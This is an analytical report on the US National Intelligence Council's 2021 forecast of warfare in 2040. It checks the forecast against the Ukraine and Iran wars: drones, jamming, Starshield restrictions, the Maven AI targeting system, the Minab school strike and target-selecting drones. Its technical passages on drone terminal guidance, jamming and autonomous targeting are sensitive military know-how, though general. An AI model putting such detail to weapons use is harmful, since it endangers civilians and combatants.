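# "The Future of the Battlefield": The US National Intelligence Council's 2021 Forecast of War in 2040

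## What the paper is and how it makes its forecast

*The Future of the Battlefield* is a short unclassified forecast of how armed forces may fight in 2040. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence community's body for long-range and cross-agency analysis, released it in the spring of 2021. The paper covers cheap sensors, artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous machines, hypersonic missiles (which fly above five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight), and the doctrines that might guide their use. The NIC expects weapons to become more accurate, faster, longer in range and more destructive. It expects the most advanced militaries to own most of these weapons, but some to come within reach of small states and armed groups. Combat could become deadlier, though not necessarily more decisive.

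### The council, its forecasters and Global Trends

The NIC belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 spy agencies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026), career officers on loan from the CIA and other agencies have filled most of the NIC's posts. They combine information from several agencies into in-depth reports for top officials.

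World Politics Review observed in *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of 'Disruption'* that most of the US government looks no further than the next election. The NIC's Strategic Futures Group was one of the few offices that looked further ahead. Mathew Burrows, later the NIC's third-ranking official, set it up in 2005 as the Long Range Analysis Unit, according to the Stimson Center's biographical page, *Mathew Burrows*.

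The group's main product was Global Trends, a public report that the NIC had issued every four years since 1997. Each edition looked about two decades ahead and came out early in a presidential term, when a new administration was writing its national security strategy. The NIC published the seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, in March 2021. Its first part covers demographics, the environment, economics and technology, where the analysts thought they could project "with a reasonable degree of confidence." The second part, on how societies and states respond, is less certain because it depends on human choices. The third consists of five scenarios, which the analysts do not offer as predictions. In the foreword, the group calls the exercise "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments."

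The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* describes five scenarios shaped by three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. In *Renaissance of Democracies*, the United States and its allies lead a democratic revival. In *A World Adrift*, states largely ignore international rules, and China gains influence from the West's troubles. In *Competitive Coexistence*, the United States and China trade heavily and compete for leadership, with a low risk of major war. In *Separate Silos*, the world breaks into self-sufficient economic and security blocs. In *Tragedy and Mobilization*, a coalition led by the European Union and China pushes through far-reaching reforms after a global food catastrophe.

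These five worlds come from *Global Trends 2040*. "The Future of the Battlefield" has no such scenarios and does not work out how war would differ among the five worlds. This omission matters because a government in *Separate Silos* would presumably buy different weapons, and more of them, than one in *Competitive Coexistence*.

The paper is one of the "Deeper Looks" that the NIC posted to accompany its main report. Its cover is dated April 2021 and its file name 14 May 2021, so it reached the public after the report it was meant to inform, which its opening note describes as already published. The Strategic Futures Group wrote the paper in consultation with outside experts and intelligence analysts, but the note says the analysis does not reflect official US policy, the full breadth of intelligence sources or the full range of views among the agencies. It is therefore one unit's considered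 opinion and can't be taken as the position of the CIA or the Pentagon's own analysts.

In a scope note, the analysts further limit the subject to how states and armed groups are likely to wage wars. They do not examine in detail why wars start, and assume that the old causes will persist, including resources, ideology, economic disparity and the pursuit of power. They also do not try to forecast every development in warfare.

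### Hardware, software and users

"The Future of the Battlefield" divides warfare into three parts and labels them with terms from computing. Hardware means the weapons and technologies. Software means doctrine, training and how forces use the hardware. Users are the states, private military companies, insurgents and terrorist groups that fight.

The analysts compare their position to that of an observer in 1919, who could easily have predicted that the next great war would involve aircraft, aircraft carriers, tanks and submarines, because all of them already existed. It would have been harder to predict how each country would use them, given its own experience and traditions, and which technologies would prevail over others. The analysts think they can likewise already see most of the weapons of 2040 in some form, but not how they will be used.

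The analogy is good up to a point, but it makes the hardware look easier to predict than it was. Radar, the long-range ballistic missile and the atomic bomb were all developed in the decades after 1919, and nobody could have foreseen them from the weapons in use during the First World War. The analogy also implies that doctrine is the difficult part, so one would expect most of the paper to cover it, yet the hardware part is by far the longest.

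That part has four headings. Connectivity covers how forces find the enemy, communicate and direct operations. Lethality is the damage weapons can do. Autonomy is about how robotics and AI change who, or what, fights and makes decisions. Sustainability is about supply: robots on dangerous supply runs, 3-D printers making spare parts near the front, medical devices on or inside soldiers' bodies, and small nuclear reactors or better batteries that would cut the need for fuel.

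Under software, the analysts set out four ways of fighting, which are the nearest thing to scenarios in the paper:

- Fast offense: a sudden salvo of hypersonic and other missiles against military and civilian infrastructure, with little visible build-up.
- Zone defense: large numbers of small, cheap uncrewed machines guarding a country's own land, sea and airspace.
- Distributed warfare: scattered forces that rely on communications and long-range weapons to fight without massing.
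- Hybrid and non-kinetic warfare: proxies, cyber operations, jamming and disinformation in the "gray zone," the space below open war.

The analysts call these visions "discrete but not mutually exclusive." One army could use all four in the same war, whereas only one of the five worlds in *Global Trends 2040* could come about in full. The analysts do not rank the four visions by likelihood.

The brief part on users contains the paper's main argument about who will gain from the new weapons. Hypersonic missiles may remain limited to great powers and wealthy states, but automated systems and cyber tools are cheaper, and weaker actors could do great damage with them. Lesser or rising powers may innovate faster because they have less to lose, have fewer old systems and can skip generations of equipment. The analysts' example is Iran's 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities with armed drones and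 cruise missiles, which briefly shut down more than 5 percent of world oil production. They add that an organization's culture, above all its openness to initiative and change, will probably determine how much it benefits from these technologies.

From these parts the analysts draw four implications for 2040:

- More states and armed groups will have access to advanced military technology.
- Airfields, command centers and other rear areas will be less safe.
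- The risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation will rise.
- Wars could be deadlier, though not necessarily decisive.

### What "likely" and "could" commit the analysts to

The projections in "The Future of the Battlefield" vary in how firmly they are worded. The analysts expect more hypersonic weapons, writing that arsenals of long-range precision weapons "are likely to include increasing numbers of hypersonic systems." They are less definite about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They write that "it is possible" that by 2040 such weapons "could roam the battlefield," which is hedged twice and claims only that this could happen.

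US intelligence agencies have an official scale for such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of percentages:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
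| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, the hypersonic projection has a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The claim about autonomous weapons can't be given a probability because "may," "could" and "possible" are not on the scale. Neither is a plain "will," which the paper uses often, as in the forecast that more numerous and accurate missiles "will pose a significant threat" to headquarters and airfields.

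It is hard to say whether the Strategic Futures Group meant its words in the official sense. The paper does not refer to the directive or include a table of probabilities. It also mixes the directive's two sets of terms, using "likely" in most places and "probably" in one. The directive strongly discourages mixing them and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does, but the paper has none. Other NIC products have been more explicit. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, as excerpted by cyberwar.nl (2012), included a note explaining that words such as "probably" and "likely" indicate a greater than even chance. It is therefore reasonable to read "likely" in the battlefield paper as 55 to 80 percent, but this is an inference.

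Such loose practice may be common. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, who recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely," calls the official scale restrictive and cumbersome and thinks analysts seldom consult it. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Feinberg, formerly of the FBI, write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that the directive brought a modest improvement, because its common vocabulary made it easier to compare different agencies' products when their conclusions differed.

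The choice of word matters most when someone checks the forecast. One failed "likely" claim proves little, since a well-judged 70 percent forecast fails three times in ten, but a batch of such claims can be scored. If the analysts make twenty "likely" claims and have judged the odds well, about eleven to sixteen should come true, and a score of five would count against them. It would count somewhat less if the claims were correlated, as many here are, since several depend on the same progress in sensors and AI. "Could" claims can't be scored this way. The claim that autonomous weapons could roam the battlefield in 2040 is right whether or not they do. To refute it, a critic would have to show that this was never possible, and twenty years of its not happening would not establish that.

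The paper's passage on sudden, heavy losses is the clearest case. The analysts write that such losses could lead a country to concede, but could also galvanize it to fight on, as Pearl Harbor did the United States. Both statements are sensible, and together they cover nearly every outcome.

The directive has a rule against this kind of excessive caution. Analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong," and should state the likelihood, timing and nature of a development clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy later. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, events that would make a judgment more or less probable. Most of the battlefield paper's projections are for 2040, but it has no indicators, and even a small rise would satisfy phrases such as "increasing numbers."

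A list of possibilities can still be useful. The stated aim of Global Trends was to help policymakers prepare for a range of futures, and a defense ministry may want to hear about a one-in-ten danger as much as a probable one. But it would want to know which of the two it was reading about, and "could" covers both. Readers can fairly judge a "could" claim by whether it drew attention to something that turned out to matter, and whether the analysts gave it about the right weight.

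### The end of the Strategic Futures Group

The group closed before it could check its forecast. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told ODNI staff about the closure. It was part of a reorganization that would cut the office from nearly 2,000 employees in February of that year to about 1,300, according to the Axios report *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. Gabbard also canceled the 2025 edition of Global Trends, which was already in draft.

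ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization gives the reasons for it, including the charge that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. According to ODNI, Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional tradecraft standards to promote political aims at odds with all the president's "national security priorities."

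ODNI makes two accusations against the draft. The first is that it breached tradecraft standards. That would be a serious fault, but an outsider cannot judge whether it happened because ODNI names no standard that the draft broke and quotes no line from it. The second is that the draft ran counter to a president's priorities, which is not a breach. Directive 203 forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to suit any "audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint."

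Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer who once served on the NIC, called the accusations nonsensical in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that hardly any other intelligence product is further removed from current policy disputes. The reports look fifteen to twenty years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions. Earlier editions raised the possibility of a global pandemic and rising migration. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

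Pillar makes a strong case about the published editions, but they cannot show what was in the draft. Politics can still affect a long-range forecast, because somebody has to choose its subjects. Former officials quoted by Straight Arrow News pointed to climate change, which had become an awkward threat to include under an administration that favors fossil fuels. Their explanation is plausible, since the environment is one of the four structural forces in *Global Trends 2040* and climate events set off the catastrophe in one of its five scenarios. The battlefield paper has no passage on climate, so it was unlikely to draw the same complaint.

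The NIC has since shrunk. In 2025 Gabbard dismissed its chair and vice chair after the council found that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut the administration's case for deportations. ODNI justified the dismissals by saying the council's former leaders had leaked classified information; Curlee and Feinberg write that the chair had refused to "rethink" the assessment. In June 2026 about 20 more NIC staff left or lost their posts, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) called the result a hollowing out of the council.

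*Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions and wants to return ODNI to its traditional functions. By November he was asking some of the departed employees to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which cites NBC News. Reviving Global Trends would take more than rehiring staff, because each edition needed months of work under the outgoing administration to be ready for the incoming one, including a review of earlier editions for lessons learned. The canceled 2025 edition was the first that could have reviewed the 2021 forecasts in this way.

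## Finding and choosing targets with sensors, networks and AI

"The Future of the Battlefield" puts connectivity first among its four hardware headings. The National Intelligence Council thinks future wars are likely to depend less on firepower and more on information, giving the advantage to the side that can collect the most vital information, analyze it quickly and get it securely to its forces. Sensors are becoming cheap enough to cover large areas, and software can sort far more data than any staff could read. Together, they could make surveillance nearly constant by 2040, and forces trying to find an enemy, the "seekers," may gain an advantage over forces trying to hide. Even submarines could become easier to detect. However, as an army gains more from its network, its enemy has more reason to attack that network.

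### The kill zone

Russia invaded Ukraine ten months after the paper's cover date, and the war has tested most of this argument. At the front, a small quadcopter with a thermal camera typically hovers over a few kilometers of ground and streams video to a command post, while larger drones and satellites watch the rear. Staff mark what they see in Delta, Ukrainian military software that combines reports from drones, satellites, radar and people on a shared digital map. An officer then assigns the target to whatever weapon is in reach. This may be artillery or a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap craft that a pilot steers through its camera, often straight into a vehicle or a soldier. The quadcopter stays overhead so the crew can see whether the attack worked and order another.

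Both armies do this day and night along the whole front. This has created a kill zone, a belt on both sides of the line where drones can spot and attack almost anything that moves. Its depth varies by sector, but by late 2025 soldiers commonly estimated it at 15 to 20 kilometers. The historian Eliot Cohen, introducing Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), writes that drones have paralyzed vehicle movement. Infantry often advance on foot in groups of two or three.

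The sensors are as cheap as the analysts expected. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, an average of some 3,300 euros each. Many drones can get through even when most are shot down. Ukraine's General Staff counted nearly 8,000 Russian Molniya and Lancet attack drones at the front in one week last autumn and said its forces had stopped nine in ten, according to *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine's front* (Vivdych, 2026). If that is right, about 800 got through, more than a hundred a day.

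On land, the advantage is already shifting to forces seeking targets over those trying to hide, well before 2040. The claim that firepower would matter less has not held up as well. Cohen notes that in 2022 Ukraine fired almost as many 155 mm shells in a day as the United States made in a month. Better information gave the Ukrainian and Russian armies more targets to shoot at, so they needed more ammunition.

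### Surprise is still possible

On 6 August 2024 several thousand Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week Ukraine claimed to control about 1,000 square kilometers. Ukrainian commanders had gathered the force under tree cover, told most of the soldiers about the attack only at the last moment, and jammed Russian drones and radios as it began. Captured Russian documents later showed that units near the border had warned of such an attack for months, so Russia needed commanders who acted on the warnings more than it needed better sensors.

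Israel made a similar mistake in Gaza, even though the border was one of the most closely watched in the world. Its intelligence services had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before 7 October 2023 but judged it beyond the group's abilities. Both failures occurred in analysis, which the NIC largely expects faster data processing to handle, although people must still decide whether they believe that the forces detected by software are about to attack.

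Armies have also found more inventive ways to hide. In March 2025 Russian soldiers walked through an empty gas pipeline to get behind Ukrainian lines at Sudzha, in Kursk, although Ukraine said it spotted them as they came out. That November Russian troops drove into the city of Pokrovsk in thick fog, which blinds small drones. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones can now shut off their engines for a nearly silent final approach, and that some fly extremely low to stay off Ukrainian radar. None of this has restored their freedom to mass tanks near the front for weeks. Surprise now seems to require bad weather, unusual secrecy or an opponent who discounts the evidence.

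### Submarines

There is no public sign of a comparable change under water. Seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies still search mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Aircraft can also look for the distortion a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so finding a submarine twice as far away requires a sensor about eight times as sensitive.

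The analysts suggest that large numbers of cheap sensors could help find submarines, but the area to be covered makes this hard. A sensor that can detect a submarine one kilometer away covers about three square kilometers. Covering the Norwegian Sea, at roughly 1.4 million square kilometers, would take some 450,000 of them, ignoring overlap and depth. With a range of ten kilometers, about 4,500 would be enough. A sensor's range therefore matters more than its price, and quieter submarines reduce that range.

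*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University, concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, later than the NIC's date. Ukraine has struck Russian submarines, but in port, where they were easy to find. The United States is building missile submarines meant to serve into the 2080s, which suggests that its navy does not expect submarines at sea to become easy to find soon. Secret programs could change this assessment, so the NIC's projection is still untested.

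### Attacks on the network

The NIC's prediction that enemies would attack the network came true almost at once. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Spoofing, the subject of one of the NIC's graphics, replaces the signal with a fake one. A transmitter imitates navigation satellites, so the receiver in a drone or ship calculates a false position. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because the real signal travels some 20,000 kilometers and arrives very faint.

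In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and emphasized the role of Russian electronic warfare in those losses. Ukraine also stopped using the American Excalibur, a GPS-guided shell, after jamming reduced its hit rate to below 10 percent, according to Ukrainian assessments that the Washington Post described in 2024. The NIC's analysts expected satellite positioning to make most weapons more accurate by 2040, but weapons that depend on it can miss when a capable enemy jams the signal.

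Fiber-optic drones are one effective answer to jamming. Each drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fiber that carries video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam or trace. Russian units used them heavily against the Ukrainian supply road into Kursk in the winter of 2024–25, and both armies now fly them. The spool adds weight and cost, and the fiber can snag or break. Jamming has also given both sides a strong reason to make drones more autonomous.

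The analysts worried that a scattered army could lose its communications and become a "disconnected and broken mosaic." Jamming has cut communications to individual units for hours or days, but it has not broken up either army as a whole. Each countermeasure has worked only until the other side changed frequency, software or the type of link.

### The Starshield restrictions

The network also depends on its suppliers. Ukraine uses Starlink, a commercial satellite service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Starshield, a version for governments and armed forces. It gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government and uses it to control reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian ones, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026). Satellite terminals on drones let crews fly them far beyond ordinary radio range.

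In mid-October 2026, Starshield terminals began losing their connection when moving faster than about 160 kilometers per hour. Troops had to cancel combat missions, The Record reported in *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) that connections were stable above 400 kilometers per hour. By 12 November the limit was back. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had affected 10 percent of missions on the first day and 50 percent on the second, and that on the third "100% of the missions fail."

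Kryzhanivska takes the last figure from Ravid's article, so its only source is one unnamed official. It can't cover all drone missions, since most FPV drones don't use Starshield and a slow drone would stay under the limit. It more likely covers fast missions that rely on the service. Those missions matter because an interceptor held to 160 kilometers per hour can't catch a jet-powered Shahed. President Zelensky said this was why many strikes on electrical substations were getting through (Taradiuk, 2026, *Starshield restrictions hamper Ukraine's ability to defend energy infrastructure from Russian drones*). Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Altman that Ukraine's mid-range strike drones had to fly more slowly and that Russia was intercepting more of them (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). Lee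 thought it was too early to judge the effect on the battlefield.

The explanations contradict each other. A SpaceX official told Altman that the Ukrainian account was false and that "there has been no change." Three days later, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said SpaceX had called the speed restrictions a technical issue (RBC-Ukraine, *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*). Musk had placed responsibility for the October limit on the US military and the administration, but sources told CBS News that the decision was his (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

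Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports that on 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave yet another account, saying Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because its contracts were unfinished. This is hard to reconcile with The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026), in which a senior Ukrainian diplomat said Kyiv already had a contract and urgently wanted to negotiate its successor. The cap was still unexplained in early December.

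The NIC's analysts did not discuss what happens when a commercial provider limits its service. Their warning about distributed forces concerns communications lost to "hostile action," and a supplier's restriction need not be hostile. They noted industry's central role in new military technology and expected commercial space services to be widely available to armies, but they treated this mainly as a way for more actors to gain advanced capabilities. Ukraine is developing its own satellites, but Altman writes that its officials concede these won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

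### Cyber operations

The analysts also expected armies to combine cyberattacks with other operations, against military networks and civilian infrastructure. Russia did so on the first day of the invasion, when its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware aimed at users of Delta. Cohen calls conflict in cyberspace constant, but says attacks amounting to lethal sabotage have yet to appear. The projection has held up, although missiles and drones have done far more damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Much of this is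 ordinary crime, and it isn't evidence that armies are fighting differently.

### How Maven helps choose targets

AI-assisted targeting uses software to sort sensor data and propose or rank targets for people to approve. The main American system is Maven, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence records. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles, launchers or buildings of interest, and the software places them on a map alongside information already on file. An analyst checks a detection and nominates it as a target. The software can then suggest which aircraft or missile should attack it, based on distance and available munitions. Officers and lawyers review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.

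Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven could do work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cohen credits AI with letting Israel conduct "orders of magnitude" more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Each target could still get a longer review, because planners prepare many targets months or years in advance and teams work in parallel. If 50 teams shared the day's list evenly, each would have about 72 minutes per target. But targets prepared in advance have to be checked again before the strike, because a building's use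 can change.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Those figures appear in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI and presents the officials' account as a Pentagon finding.

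In July the inquiry still lacked a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings that month, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

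Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Nobody has publicly shown which part of the system, if any, proposed the school as a target.

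*The Future of the Battlefield* also warns that AI does well at "well-bounded tasks" but goes wrong when it meets confusing or unexpected input. It describes autonomous weapons that might shut down, wander off or attack their own side in the chaos of combat. Maven has shown a similar weakness in identifying tanks. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson reported that it identified them correctly about 60 percent of the time, while soldiers did so 84 percent of the time, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow.

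If the officials are right, the input at Minab was an ordinary record that was out of date. Snow in an image can lower the software's confidence score, but an old record of a military building looks like any other record. Human approval doesn't help much if the person approving sees the same record. A better model might cope with snow, but correcting an outdated file requires a new satellite image and enough staff to check it.

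Such errors also happened before AI, as in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because US databases did not show that the embassy had moved. Software like Maven lets a small staff handle many more targets, so there are more old records to check and perhaps fewer people to check them. The analysts thought it likely that by 2040 AI-derived military decisions would draw on satellite data in real time. Maven already draws on satellite data, but the images used at Minab were apparently far from real-time.

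## Drones, robots and weapons that choose their own targets

In "The Future of the Battlefield," the National Intelligence Council treats autonomy as a technology that lets existing machines work with less human involvement, for longer and in more dangerous places. Its analysts make four claims about it:

- Uncrewed vehicles, already common in the air, are likely to spread on land and at sea.
- By 2040 lethal weapons could be choosing and attacking their own targets, since some governments may not insist on a human role in decisions to fire.
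- Swarms of machines could communicate with one another and change their tactics and targets during an attack.
- AI-driven weapons could malfunction or turn on their own side in the confusion of combat.

The analysts call the spread of uncrewed vehicles likely, but say only that the other developments could happen. Those claims are also harder to check, because witnesses can see where a drone hits but not what its software was doing beforehand.

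### Land robots

Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles, or land robots, completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs, which the NIC's analysts had singled out as an ideal job for them. Trucks can no longer cross the kill zone to bring up ammunition or collect the wounded, so robots do it. They also lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack.

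The figures come from Ukraine's Defense Ministry. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment. This gives them an incentive to record every mission, so some of the growth may come from more complete records. But even if the true October figure were half the reported one, missions would have doubled since January.

People still drive nearly all of these robots by remote control. In October Ukraine's Lava regiment carried out what Auto24's *Водитель в зоне риска больше не нужен* (2026) calls the world's first combat supply mission with AI driving. The software drove almost all of a 20-kilometer route in the Kharkiv region. Driving is harder to automate than flying because a drone at 100 meters meets few obstacles, while a land robot has to get past craters, mud and wrecks. The NIC's projection has come true early on land, but mostly with machines that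 have little autonomy.

### From remote piloting to target selection

Weapons become autonomous by degrees:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Keeps the drone stable | Flies it all the way into the target |
| Autonomous navigation | Finds the way without satellites, by comparing camera images with stored ones | Sets the destination |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch | Picks the target, then lets go of the controls |
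| Target suggestion | Finds and classifies possible targets | Approves or rejects each attack |
| Target selection | Finds, chooses and attacks | Sets the search area and types of target before launch |

Jamming is the main reason armies turn to the systems lower in this table. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit their target with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official blamed the misses mainly on jamming and predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent.

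The radio link between a drone and its pilot tends to fail just before impact. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer on the target vehicle has more effect the closer the drone gets. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 meters from it, the jamming reaches the drone 400 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

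Terminal guidance lets a drone keep steering toward its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot centers the target on the screen and locks on. The software stores that patch of the image, looks for the closest match in every new frame and steers to keep it in the middle. The pilot still needs a working link to find the target, so Trench Art goes too far when it writes that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone crews.

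The technique spread quickly. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found only limited uses of AI in either side's drones. That September the Ukrainian companies Vyriy and The Fourth Law announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal guidance, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. A year later Ukraine's Defense Ministry said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January, according to Shpodareva's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). The ministry also said that its forces were using more than 70 types of AI or machine-vision system to strike targets.

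The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS. It gives a success rate of around 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, which it defines broadly as removing the need for constant piloting. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. However, 10 to 20 percent is about what the official quoted in 2024 expected of beginners. For a pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time, the same software would roughly double the rate. CSIS also cautions that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius."

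The ministry's own test, in September 2026, had stricter requirements for the target but not for the number of attempts. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts. The results show that the technology works on moving vehicles, but they don't confirm a hit rate of 80 percent, because a system that hits only half the time would still pass half the time.

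Some drones can also find their own targets. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the drone's software picks out a target from a stored database, locks on and steers the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

### Weapons that select targets

Whether autonomous weapons are new depends on the definition. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. In March 2021, weeks before the date on the NIC's paper, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that any had killed someone that way. So the weapons the analysts thought possible by 2040 arguably already existed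 when they wrote. Since then, software has become able to recognize a truck or a building through an ordinary camera, on a computer cheap enough to lose with the weapon.

The most detailed public case is a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected the target itself. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built for AI, whose unencrypted object-recognition code they could still read, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Such code is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence that no operator was watching and approving the strike in the last seconds. Proving that would take a flight log or evidence that the drone had no working link to an operator.

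On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports 29 drones and nine deaths, while The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports 35 drones and ten deaths.

Kryzhanivska writes that these drones had autonomous guidance and links them to an investigation by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and the technology site AIN. The investigation, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), came out shortly before the attack. It covers the technology Russia has developed since about 2022 but not the particular drones that hit Kyiv.

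Molfar says terminal guidance and navigation without satellites are already in use. Neither is new. American Tomahawk missiles were matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does this with a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. The newer Susanin module, which Russia fits to jet-powered Geran drones and to the Molniya, uses a credit-card-sized computer of the Raspberry Pi 4 class. Kryzhanivska says such a computer costs about $100.

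Molfar relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for its account of drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose targets without an operator. It says that detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer, such as the Jetson Orin. The $100 computer can therefore handle navigation and probably terminal guidance. Nobody has publicly shown that a computer at that price selected targets in Kyiv.

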